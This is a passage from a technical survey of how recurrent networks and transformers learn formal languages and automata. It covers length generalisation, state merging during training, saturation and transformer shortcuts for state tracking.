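A machine can sort such a string by counting how often each of the five digits occurs and then writing out that many of each. The counts can grow without limit, so a finite automaton can't store them, and a single stack can't keep several separate counts. Bucket sort therefore belongs to the level of the hierarchy that requires a tape, although five counters are a much more limited memory than a tape. Machines with counters can recognise all regular languages and some languages from the higher levels.

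An LSTM can use its cell state as a set of counters, because its gates let it add to or subtract from a running total at each symbol. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) trained small LSTMs on strings of brackets up to 50 symbols long and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. At each symbol, the network had to predict which brackets could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

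With one kind of bracket, nine of ten LSTMs were perfect and the tenth scored 99.98 per cent. The next test used two kinds of bracket that had to balance independently, so that ([)] was allowed. This takes two counters, and the median score was 99.35 per cent. When the brackets also had to be properly nested, the median dropped to 0.2 per cent. After ([, the only closing bracket allowed is ], so the network has to remember the order in which the brackets opened, which requires a stack. Properly nested brackets are context-free, while independently balanced brackets are context-sensitive, one level higher in the Chomsky hierarchy, so the LSTMs did much better on the language that the hierarchy ranks as harder.

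The transformer's success on bucket sort has a different source, which is probably in part the scoring. If the count of one digit is off by one, each later boundary between blocks of digits shifts by one place. With five digits, that makes at most four symbols wrong in a sorted string of 500, whereas the same error in parity makes the whole answer wrong. Attention on its own ignores order, which suits bucket sort because the order of the input doesn't affect the sorted string. This doesn't fully explain the success, because order doesn't affect parity or Cycle Navigation either, and the transformer failed both. Delétang and colleagues suggest that the failures also occur because positional encodings take on unfamiliar values in long strings.

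Whether a transformer passes a tape task can also depend on how it produces its output. Delétang and colleagues repeated the tasks with longer answers using a transformer that writes one symbol at a time and reads back what it has written. Its best score on bucket sort was 40.4, but it scored 100 on duplicate string, where the first transformer had scored 52.8. In duplicate string, the symbol to copy is always the same distance back within a given string, which may make the task easy for relative positional encodings. Later work on transformers replaced the hierarchy as a predictor with C-RASP, the counting language that *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) connected to length generalisation.

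### The same tasks with accept or reject answers

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object to using transduction. They argue that the Chomsky hierarchy is about accepting and rejecting strings, so the earlier results are evidence about a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge the difference but consider it harmless, because the machines at each level have the same memory whether or not they produce output.

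Butoi and colleagues converted the tasks back into languages. In their version of Cycle Navigation, for example, the string contains the moves followed by a final position, and the network must decide whether the string is valid. They generated half of the invalid strings at random, made the other half by editing a few symbols of valid ones, and checked every string against the true rule. They trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths up to 500.

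The transformer was still weak on parity, with an average accuracy of 56 per cent against 90 for the LSTM. On even pairs, transformers averaged 99 per cent, LSTMs 83 and simple RNNs 60, whereas in the earlier study the two recurrent networks had been perfect and the transformer had averaged 67.7. The transformer also no longer did well on bucket sort, averaging 63 per cent, but it scored 97 per cent on another counting task, deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s.

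The change to accept-or-reject answers may not be the only reason for these differences. Butoi and colleagues also used a fixed set of 10,000 training strings instead of generating new ones throughout training, and their RNNs had several layers. The transformer's failure on parity is therefore a much more robust finding than any ranking of architectures on even pairs.

### The caveats in the original study

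Delétang and colleagues say that their claims are limited to the tasks and training procedure they used. They can't rule out that an architecture could solve some other task above its level in the Chomsky hierarchy, or fail one at or below it. A network's failure shows only that their training did not find weights that solve the task, and such weights may exist.

Passing the test is also limited evidence of generalisation, because the test stops at length 500. To claim that a network would be correct at every length, one would have to extract and analyse the automaton it implements. The capped counter would pass the parity test almost perfectly if it counted up to 300 instead of 40, because only about three in a million random strings of length 500 contain more than 300 ones.

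The maximum length of 500 symbols also weakens the benchmark's link to the hierarchy, as Delétang and colleagues point out. There are only finitely many strings up to that length, and any finite set of strings is a regular language, so in principle a huge finite automaton could handle every task. They argue that success is still strong evidence that a network learned the correct algorithm, because the test strings have the structure of an infinite language and are far longer than those in training. Some of the networks that passed lost a little accuracy as the strings got longer, which the researchers attribute to small numerical errors that accumulate with each update of the network's state or memory.

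## How recurrent networks come to run an automaton

In Delétang and colleagues' best runs, the RNN and the LSTM solved parity on long strings. To do this, a network must somehow use its continuous hidden state as if it could take only a few values.

### Early networks and the automata extracted from them

In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), Giles, Miller and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on regular languages and then extracted automata from the trained networks. In a second-order network, each weight multiplies the product of one hidden unit's value and one input symbol. The weights therefore resemble a transition table, which also pairs a state with a symbol.

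The extraction method divides the range of each hidden unit into a few equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. With two units and three intervals each, there are nine boxes. The method starts in the box that contains the initial hidden state, feeds the network a 0 and a 1 separately, and notes which boxes the network lands in. It repeats this from every new box until no more appear. Each visited box becomes a state of the automaton, and a standard algorithm combines states that accept the same continuations.

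In a companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton, which they did not look at. They trained networks on 1,000 of its strings, extracted automata with different numbers of intervals, and chose the small one that came up most often, which turned out to be the hidden automaton. The networks themselves made errors on the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually on under 1 per cent of them, whereas the extracted automaton was right at every length. They also extracted automata during training on a simpler four-state language, and found that the number of states started small, rose, and then fell to four.

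In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) tested such networks on much longer strings. For each of several training sets from a random ten-state automaton, they trained 25 networks with eight hidden units. From each network they extracted several automata and picked the smallest one that fitted the training strings. The table shows average error rates.

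| Training strings | Tested on | Network | Smallest fitting automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 300 | up to 15 symbols | 9.74% | 3.21% |
| 300 | 100 symbols | 26.23% | 12.00% |
| 300 | 1,000 symbols | 25.89% | 12.39% |

Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to hidden states that become less stable as strings get longer. The automaton avoids this problem because it returns to an exact state after every symbol. However, the networks did no worse at length 1,000 than at length 100, which is hard to explain if errors accumulate. Some networks may have drifted within the first 100 symbols and then settled into a stable but wrong pattern.

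Watrous and Kuhn reported more favourable early results in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, with networks that recognised strings of any length correctly. But an extracted automaton is only a model of the network. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, point out that a recurrent network can learn a language that isn't regular. No finite automaton matches such a network, but the box method would still return one.

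### Parity from strings of up to ten symbols

The early papers showed that trained networks often contain an automaton, but not why training produces one. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied this question using parity. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols, using plain gradient descent with no penalty on the weights. The trained network was still correct on strings of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in training.

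To extract the automaton, they ran the network on every training string and recorded the final hidden state. They assigned two strings to the same automaton state if their hidden states were less than one hundredth of the standard deviation of all the hidden states apart. If two strings lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network will treat any continuation of them identically. They found the transitions by feeding the network one more symbol from each state, and used the network's answer in that state as the state's output.

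Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the extraction throughout training. At first the weights were small and random, and the automaton had only a few states with arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, in which every training string had its own state. A tree for binary strings of up to ten symbols has 2,047 states, including one for the empty string. In this phase the network has memorised the training set, and an eleventh symbol takes it to a hidden state that training never shaped.

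Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once enough had merged, every transition led to an existing state, so the automaton was finite and determined the network's behaviour on strings of any length. The error on longer strings dropped suddenly, at the same time for every length tested. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the merging was not caused by the whole space shrinking.

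This resembles the rise and fall in the number of states that Giles and colleagues had seen three decades earlier.

### Why gradient descent merges states

The strings 0 and 11 leave the parity automaton in the same state, so they need the same answers whatever follows. If their hidden states are close together and the network answers correctly after 0 but not after 11, then moving the hidden state of 11 towards that of 0 also moves its answer towards the correct one, because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull the two hidden states together. The strings 0 and 1 need different answers, so pulling their hidden states together would increase the loss.

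Van Rossem and Saxe turned this intuition into a model of two nearby hidden states. The model ignores the details of the architecture and treats the hidden states and the outputs as things that training can adjust freely. Let d₀ be the initial distance between the two hidden states and N the number of continuations that both strings have in the training data. The final distance d is then given by

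d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

A = d₀² − N · r · s

B² = N · r · (average squared difference between the correct outputs)

Here r is how fast training moves the hidden states relative to how fast it changes the outputs, and s is how steeply the network's outputs initially change between the two hidden states.

If the correct outputs for two states differ after at least one continuation, B is not zero and the states stay apart. If the outputs agree after every continuation, B is zero and the formula reduces to d² = A/2 + |A|/2. This equals A when A is positive, so the states stay apart, and zero when A is negative, so they merge. Two states therefore merge only if their correct outputs agree after every continuation and N · r · s is larger than d₀².

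The second requirement depends on the initial weights. Let G be the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between two hidden states. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that the states merge roughly when

C < N · G^(n − m)

where C is a constant that depends on the architecture, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of their shortest continuation in the data, which is zero here because a string can simply end.

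For example, if G = 0.1, the right-hand side is 511 × 100, or about 51,000, for two strings of length 2, which share 511 continuations in this training set. Two strings of length 8 share only seven continuations, but for them it is 7 × 100,000,000, or 700 million. Long strings therefore merge much more easily than short ones, and smaller initial weights make merging even easier.

The experiments agreed with the model. In all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged, the two states agreed on all future outputs. Merging began only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the scale of the initial weights, they found a sharp boundary. Networks with too little data or too large a scale kept the tree and scored 50 per cent on strings of length 100, while those past the boundary scored 100 per cent, though all the networks had fitted their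 training strings.

This version of the model does not explain why the tree appears first, because it predicts that agreeing states move steadily closer. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore studied a version in which the two hidden states can move at different speeds, so they can move apart before they merge. A longer string passes through the same weights more times, which should make its hidden state move faster during training. As expected, pairs of strings with very different lengths were more likely to have hidden states that moved apart first.

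These models describe two states at a time. They leave out interactions across the whole network, noise, and regularisation (a penalty on the weights, often added to the loss).

### Redundant states and the guarantee

The final automaton had far more states than the two parity needs. Some agreeing pairs did not merge because their strings were too short, and others probably because the two never came close enough to affect each other. The extra states were redundant, because combining those that always give the same answers left exactly the two-state parity machine. The number of states in a trained network is therefore a poor guide to whether it has learned the rule.

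Van Rossem and Saxe also state that if the training data contain every string up to a length equal to the number of states in the true automaton, any finite learned automaton that fits the data must be equivalent to the true one. This is too strong as stated. Parity has only two states, and a counter capped at 10 would fit every string up to length two without being equivalent to the parity automaton.

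The guarantee also needs a condition on the learned automaton. For parity trained on all strings of up to ten symbols, it is enough that each learned state can be reached by a string of at most nine symbols. Adding one more symbol to that string gives another training string, which the network answers correctly. So each 0 must lead to a state with the same answer and each 1 to a state with the opposite answer, and the automaton computes parity at every length. The counter capped at 10 fails this condition because the only training string that reaches its last state is ten 1s, and no training string continues from there.

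The network comes to meet the condition by merging hidden states. The hidden state of a ten-symbol string has to match that of some shorter string whose continuations were in the training data.

### Other automata and a transformer

The same pattern appeared when van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks on randomly generated automata with one to seven states. It also appeared when they used a different activation function (the nonlinear function inside the update), and even when they added a sudden jump to the output function, although the results were noisier. A broader study, *Representing Formal Languages* (2019), trained recurrent networks on 500 regular languages and found that their hidden states could generally be matched to the states of the true automaton, or to groups of them.

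The transformer result was less clear. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and counted its distinct internal states during training. The hidden activations showed no clear merging, but the attention patterns first split and then merged. The count depended heavily on the threshold for treating two states as the same. A much larger threshold gave a single state throughout training, and a much smaller one gave the maximum number. All the problems in this task have the same length, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer strings. A transformer has no step that it applies once per symbol, so merged states do not form a transition table as they do in a recurrent network.

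### Numerical drift and saturation

Merging brings hidden states close together during training, but the network must also keep them there on long strings. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed when this works. They set the weights by hand, with one hidden unit for each state of the automaton. The unit for the current state should be near 1 and the others near 0. Each weight has strength H, and a unit that has to keep its value x from one symbol to the next updates it to

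1 / (1 + e^((H/2)(1 − 2x)))

With H = 3, a unit that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.77, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.60, and then towards 0.5, where a stored 1 looks the same as a stored 0. With H = 6, a unit pushed down to 0.8 recovers to 0.86, 0.90 and 0.91, and settles near 0.93. Every starting value moves to 0.5 when H is below 4, but when H is above 4 there are two stable values, one low and one high, and each attracts nearby values.

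Training on short strings may not penalise the leak. After four symbols, the unit with H = 3 is still above 0.5, so a network that treats any value above 0.5 as a 1 gives the right answer.

Omlin and Giles proved that a large enough H keeps the network correct on strings of any length, and that larger automata need a larger H because the small leftover signals from other units add up. They built a network for a random automaton with 100 states and tested it on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. It made no errors once H exceeded 6.3.

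Large weights work because they saturate the units, pushing them to the flat ends of the activation function. For example, tanh rises from 0 to 0.76 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but only from 0.995 to 0.999 as its input goes from 3 to 4. Small errors in a saturated unit's input therefore barely change its output.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, made training produce saturation by adding random noise to the input of each unit. With the noise, the network could give reliable answers only by moving its active units to the flat ends of tanh. They trained networks with 20 hidden units on nine regular languages, including parity, and on addition. The hidden states formed compact clusters, and the automata extracted from them were the smallest correct ones.

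The researchers then tested two of the languages on strings of a million symbols, although no training string was longer than 100. The networks trained with noise stayed at 100 per cent accuracy. An ordinary LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on one language, and much earlier on the other, which requires remembering the first symbol. When they pushed the hidden states of the noise-trained networks out of their clusters, the states returned within a few symbols.

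Even a test on a million symbols cannot prove that a network is correct at every length. Anselmi (2026) gives such a proof in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* for a much smaller problem, adding two binary numbers digit by digit, where the network has to remember whether to carry a 1. He trained networks with as few as two tanh units on as few as 16 additions, using a special loss function. For some of the resulting solutions, he proved that the hidden states stay within separate regions, and that each input maps every point of a region into the interior of the correct next one. Small errors therefore cannot build up, and the network is exact at every length. He also showed that nearby weights work, so the solution does not depend on infinite precision.

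### Training objectives that prefer another rule

Saturation does not solve the problem for a network that counts, because the count has to keep taking new values. He and Wu prove that, for every training length, any learner whose answers depend on a quantity that keeps growing has a competing solution like the capped counter.

LSTMs often learn to count imperfectly. A common test is the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of n a's followed by n b's. In *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018) found that how far an LSTM generalises on such languages depends on the range of training lengths and on how often each length occurs. Extra hidden units made the results more stable from one stage of training to the next but did not necessarily help the LSTM generalise to longer strings.

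Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, argue that the training objective causes the failure to generalise. They built an LSTM by hand, with three hidden units, that handles aⁿbⁿ correctly for every n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with n up to 21. The best trained network was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 its counter had drifted enough that it began to accept strings with one b too few.

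One of the trained networks had a slightly lower training loss than the hand-built network, 0.357 against 0.358, although its accuracy on the test strings was only about 65 per cent. The task is to predict each next symbol, which before the first b means estimating how likely another a is. The training sample never matches the true probabilities exactly, so a network that fits chance variations in the sample can have a lower training loss than one that follows the exact rule.

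Regularisation made the problem worse. The hand-built LSTM uses weights of 127 to saturate its gates, and the usual penalties measure complexity by the size of the weights. With a common penalty on the squares of the weights, the hand-built network's total loss was about 37,000, compared with 42 for the best trained network.

This argument applies only partly to parity. The answer to a parity question is certain, so without a penalty on large weights the exact rule reaches the lowest possible loss, but so does the memorising tree. The difficulty is that training may find either one, and the data and initial weights affect which it finds. A weight penalty could still favour a leaky solution over a saturated one.

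Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, minimum description length, which adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the data with the network's help. They write each weight as a fraction, so 2/5 takes 13 bits, 127 takes 19 and 377/1000 takes 41. The hand-built network scored better than the trained one, about 3,900 against 5,900, and was the best network in the neighbourhood they searched. They acknowledge that a better-scoring network that gets the language wrong could exist outside that neighbourhood.

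The bit count jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used an evolutionary search instead, which mutates networks and keeps those with the best scores. The search found small networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and addition, simple enough for the researchers to prove correct for inputs of any length.

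## How transformers compute automata without stepping through them

Van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent networks could process 10,000 symbols because they applied the same update 10,000 times. A transformer has too few layers to compute one transition per layer on long strings, so it has to compute the effect of many symbols at once.

Liu and colleagues call such a solution a shortcut. A shortcut is a sequence of networks, one for each string length T, that compute the automaton's exact states, with the number of layers growing more slowly than T. Some networks fit this definition only because they are enormous. A one-layer lookup table for binary strings of 100 symbols would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries. A network could split a binary string of 10,000 symbols into 100 chunks and process one chunk per layer, but each layer would then have to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ possible chunks. Liu and colleagues therefore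 look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with string length and the size of the automaton.

The definition allows a different network for each length, but a length test requires one set of weights to work at every length.

### Parity of 11010011 in two ways

The string 11010011 contains five 1s, so its parity is odd. A transformer can work this out by counting. The last position attends equally to all eight symbols, which gives the average, 5/8. Multiplying by the length, 8, gives the count, 5, and the small network that follows attention turns 5 into "odd". This takes one layer, however long the string is.

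Converting the count to an answer takes the most units. Liu and colleagues do this with rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four of these units make a bump, a function that equals 1 close to one chosen count and 0 at every other count. For a string of eight symbols, the network can add bumps at 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the sum is 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. Strings of up to 40 symbols need 20 bumps, or 80 units, and strings of up to 400 symbols need 800 units.

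The sum is always 0 beyond the last bump, so a network built this way for 40 symbols would output "even" for every count above 40, as the 41-state capped counter does. A periodic unit would avoid the problem, since sin²(πn/2) is 1 for odd n and 0 for even n, but standard transformers do not have one.

The other method treats each symbol as a function that flips or keeps the state, and combines these functions in pairs. The pairs 11, 01, 00 and 11 become keep, flip, keep and keep. Combining neighbours again gives flip and keep, and a last round gives flip. The machine started at "even", so the answer is "odd".

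A transformer can combine the automaton's transition functions for every position at the same time. In layer 1, each position combines its own function with that of the position before it. In layer 2, it combines its result with the result from two places back, and in layer 3 with the result from four places back.

| Symbol | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | flip | flip | keep | flip | keep | keep | flip | flip |
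| After layer 1 | flip | keep | flip | flip | flip | keep | flip | keep |
| After layer 2 | flip | keep | keep | flip | keep | flip | keep | keep |
| After layer 3 | flip | keep | keep | flip | flip | flip | keep | flip |

After layer 3, each column holds the effect of the whole string up to that point, so the bottom row gives the running parity.

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can compute any finite automaton without stepping through it. In their construction, each position stores a function as a list that gives the next state for each current state. In each layer, one attention head fetches the list from the right distance back, another fetches the position's own list, and the feedforward network composes the two. An input of T symbols needs log₂ T layers, rounded up, which is 7 for 100 symbols. Each position needs 2|Q| + 2 numbers, where |Q| is the number of states, so parity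 takes 6 and the permutation task takes 242.

With this method, seven layers can combine at most 128 symbols, so at position 129 the network would leave out the first symbol and get the parity wrong whenever that symbol is a 1. The construction also needs sharper attention weights as T grows, so a network built for one length may not work at another.

### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem and constant-depth shortcuts

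A single layer can compute parity by counting because the order of the symbols does not matter. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem splits every finite automaton into flip-flops and indivisible reversible machines, which gives a way to do something similar for many automata where order does matter.

*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) identifies the reversible machines with the finite simple groups. These are the counters with a prime number of states and certain larger groups in which the order of combining elements matters, such as A5, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

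The flip-flops and reversible machines form a chain in which each part reads only the input symbol and the current states of the parts before it. A transformer can therefore compute the first part's state at every position, then the second's, and so on. The number of layers depends on the number of parts, not on the length of the string.

One example is an automaton that tracks a marker's direction of travel and its position on a ring of three positions, 0, 1 and 2. The symbol "advance" moves the marker one step in its current direction, and "reverse" changes the direction. Order matters, because advancing and then reversing leaves a different state from reversing and then advancing. The automaton is still a chain of two counters, one for the direction and one for the position.

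Suppose the marker starts at 0, facing forwards, and the string is advance, reverse, advance, advance, reverse, advance. Step by step, the four advances move the marker to 1, 0, 2 and 0. A transformer can instead count the reversals before each advance, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2. An even count means the marker is facing forwards and an odd count means backwards, so the advances are worth +1, −1, −1 and +1. Attention in a later layer adds these to get 0, the marker's final position. A longer string requires larger counts but no more layers.

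This automaton is equivalent to the permutation task for three objects, because turning and flipping a triangle rearranges its corners in all six possible ways. Li and colleagues use this to show that tracking three objects has a constant-depth solution. Counters whose size is not prime can also be split into smaller counters. For example, the counts modulo 2 and modulo 3 determine the count modulo 6, so a total with remainders 1 and 2 respectively must have remainder 5 modulo 6.

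A transformer can compute a flip-flop with a single attention head that attends to the most recent write. An automaton is solvable if it can be decomposed into a chain of flip-flops and counters, and Liu and colleagues prove that every solvable automaton has a constant-depth shortcut. Solvable automata include all modular counters, brackets nested up to a fixed depth, and the permutations of three or four objects.

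The constant can still be large. The general bound on the number of layers grows faster than the square of the number of states, and the bound on width grows at least exponentially. The theorem also doesn't show how training could find the chain it proves to exist.

Some automata have much shallower solutions than the general bound gives. One example is a line of four positions, 0 to 3, where a move past either end has no effect. Starting from 0, the moves right, right, right, right, left lead to position 2. Adding up all the moves gives 3, because the sum includes the fourth move, which had no effect. A transformer can instead find the most recent visit to an end and add up only the moves since then. Here, that visit is at position 3 after the fourth move, and the one move left since then gives 2. Liu and colleagues prove that this takes two layers for a line of any length.

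Whether a single transformer can run all of these parts on strings of every length depends on how one idealises attention. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* studies transformers that attend equally to all the positions with the highest score and have enough precision to represent positions in the string. For each solvable automaton, one network of this kind works at every length, with eight layers for each counter. Transformers with the usual softmax attention and fixed precision everywhere else cannot express even all the automata made only of flip-flops. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) also casts doubt on whether transformers can implement the flip-flop itself, and breaks it down into smaller pieces that attention heads can implement.

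### Why S5 probably has no constant-depth shortcut

The permutations of five objects are different because they can simulate logical circuits, as David Barrington proved in 1986.

Let a be the rearrangement of five objects that moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Let b do the same with places 3, 4 and 5. If we do a, then b, then undo a, then undo b, the objects in places 1 and 4 return to where they started, but the object in place 2 ends up in place 3, the one in place 3 in place 5, and the one in place 5 in place 2.

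If we leave out a and its inverse, only b and its inverse remain, and nothing moves. Leaving out b and its inverse has the same effect. The sequence therefore rotates three objects only when both a and b are present, which makes it an AND gate. The output is also a rotation of three objects, so it can be an input to another such gate, and the gates can be nested to any depth. Each level of nesting makes the string four times as long.

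This construction fails with three or four objects. With three, nesting one gate inside another always leaves every object in place, and with four, the same happens after one more level of nesting. Solvable groups are those in which nesting always has this result after a fixed number of levels.

NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a number of layers proportional to log T when each gate has at most two inputs. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers when each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. In both cases the number of gates can grow only polynomially with T. A transformer with fixed depth, polynomial width and about log T bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Barrington's construction turns every problem in NC¹ into tracking five objects, so if such a transformer could track five objects at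 every length, the two classes would be the same.

Most researchers believe that the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes. So the claim that S5 has no constant-depth shortcut rests on a conjecture. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) extends the claim from worst cases to random strings. If the two classes differ, there are infinitely many lengths at which no constant-depth shortcut can predict the result of a random string of A5 rearrangements much better than by guessing.

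An automaton that is not solvable can have five states, fewer than the 60 that Liu and colleagues give as the minimum. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) uses two rearrangements of five places. One swaps places 1 and 2 and also 3 and 4, and the other rotates places 1, 3 and 5. Together they generate all of A5. An automaton that tracks one object through a string of these two symbols has five states, and the same argument rules out a constant-depth solution.

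None of this prevents a transformer from tracking five objects at one particular length, since pairing needs only seven layers for 100 symbols.

### Nineteen automata at length 100

These theorems concern what weights can express, but training might not find such weights. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2022 on 19 automata, with strings of 100 symbols. Seven were counters with two to eight states, and two more ran parity counters side by side, one with two counters and the other with three. Another seven were groups in which the order of multiplication matters, including A5 and S5. Of the last three, one tracked two kinds of brackets nested up to four deep, and the others tracked movement along lines of four and nine positions.

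The transformers were similar to GPT-2 and had 1 to 16 layers. They had to give the automaton's state after every symbol, and accuracy was the share of symbols for which the state was correct. The researchers did 20 runs for each automaton and depth. For each automaton, the table shows the smallest depth that appears to have been enough for the best run to exceed 99 per cent accuracy, along with the accuracies at 8 and 16 layers.

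| Automaton | Layers enough | Best run, 8 layers | Median run, 8 layers | Median run, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Line of nine positions | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 2 | 99.7 | 84.9 | 99.3 |
| A5 | 7 | 100 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Permutations of four objects | 13 | 72.5 | 43.6 | 97.8 |
| Permutations of five objects (S5) | 13 | 51.8 | 37.6 | 99.1 |

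The best run on each of the 19 automata scored above 99 per cent. The networks had far fewer than one layer per transition, so they must have learned shortcuts of some kind.

The required depths match the theory only loosely. Automata without counters were the easiest to learn, and S5 was among the hardest. But A5, which probably has no constant-depth shortcut, needed fewer layers than S4, the group of permutations of four objects, which does have one. Liu and colleagues point out that larger groups give the network more informative training labels, and the experiment does not control for this. It also used only one string length, so it cannot show whether the required depth grows with length.

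The best of 20 runs overstates how reliably the networks trained. The median eight-layer network scored only 84.9 per cent on parity. For three parity counters side by side, the best 16-layer run scored 80.6 per cent and the median run 48.4, although shallower networks had solved the task. Accuracy sometimes fell as training continued. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports a worse result, with transformers failing to learn its hardest tasks even at the training lengths.

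Liu and colleagues examined the attention weights for the line of nine positions, but did not try to identify the full computation inside each network. In a four-layer network, a head in the first layer attended evenly to all earlier moves, which is consistent with adding them up. Heads in the last layer attended to the most recent visit to the left or right end and ignored everything before it. These patterns match the two steps in their theoretical construction.

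Another experiment weakened the training signal by leaving some of the states out of the training data at random. Transformers remained accurate on parity but got much worse on S5 as more states were left out, while an LSTM remained accurate on both.

### New shares of 1s, new counts and longer strings

If a network solves parity by counting 1s, it should make errors on counts that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues tested this with networks trained on strings of 40 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. About 96 per cent of such strings contain between 14 and 26 1s. Only about one in 11 million contains 36 or more, and 36 is the typical number when nine symbols in ten are 1s.

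At this length, the transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the probability of a 1, which was varied from 5 to 95 per cent, moved away from one half, while the LSTM's stayed perfect. When the networks were scored separately for each number of 1s, accuracy fell as the count moved away from the values common in training.

The networks did worse on low counts than on high ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the networks had also learned a link between count and position. In training, a low count usually occurs early in a string, so even a familiar count such as 3 is unfamiliar at position 38. Shifting the position numbers at random during training made the networks much better at low counts, which supports this explanation.

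The length test covered parity and nested brackets, using strings of 8 to 128 symbols. The LSTM had perfect accuracy throughout, but the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40 symbols.

Two controls tested how much of the failure comes from unfamiliar positions. In the first, the researchers added a random number between 0 and 400 to all the position numbers in each training batch, so the networks saw every position number used in the test even though their training strings still had only 40 symbols. In the second, they removed the positional encodings altogether. Both changes made the networks considerably better on long strings, but neither made them perfect, so unfamiliar positions explain much of the failure but not all of it. On parity, unfamiliar counts are a natural explanation for the rest, since a string of 128 symbols typically contains about 64 ones, more than any string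 of 40 can.

Without the encodings, these networks still have some information about position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so later positions can attend to more of the input.

Liu and colleagues use these results to distinguish two meanings of "shortcut". In machine learning, the word often means a statistical shortcut, a pattern that fits the training data but is not the real rule. They define a computational shortcut, which can be correct but can become a statistical shortcut if training teaches only part of it. For example, the parity automaton has only two states, and both occur often in short strings. But a network that counts relies on the number of 1s, which takes only some of its possible values in short strings. The network can therefore learn the right method without learning whether a count of 64 is even or odd.

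### Writing out the states

Liu and colleagues made the transformer work step by step by giving it a scratchpad, a place to write intermediate results. They trained it on strings in which each symbol was followed by the automaton's state, so the parity string 1101 became 1, odd, 1, even, 0, even, 1, odd. At test time, the network wrote each state itself and used it to work out the next one.

The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings, because a network can ignore the written states and count the original symbols, as it did before. A recency bias gives more attention to nearby positions. A network that attends only to the current symbol and the last written state has to compute one transition at a time. With both the scratchpad and this bias, the transformer remained accurate on longer strings and when the share of 1s changed.

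Recency bias would probably not help by itself, because parity depends on every symbol, not just the recent ones. Combining it with writing out each state also loses the main benefit of a shortcut, which is that it needs only one pass. A network that writes out 1,000 states has to run 1,000 times in sequence.

### Two algorithms inside trained networks

To look more closely at what such networks compute, Li and colleagues later fine-tuned language models to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. Most of the models were versions of Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. The researchers considered four ways a network might solve the task and worked out what each would look like inside the network. It might step through the string one symbol per layer, use a fixed number of layers regardless of the string's length, combine the rearrangements in pairs, or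 use a parity count together with pairing.

Researchers have used activation patching to test whether a transformer combines rearrangements in pairs. They took two strings that differed only in the first rearrangement and ran the network on the altered one. At a chosen layer, they replaced the network's internal vectors for the first few positions with those from the original string, then measured how far the network's answer moved back towards its answer to the original string. If the network works by pairing, the effect of the first rearrangement reaches positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the number of positions that must be replaced doubles with each layer.

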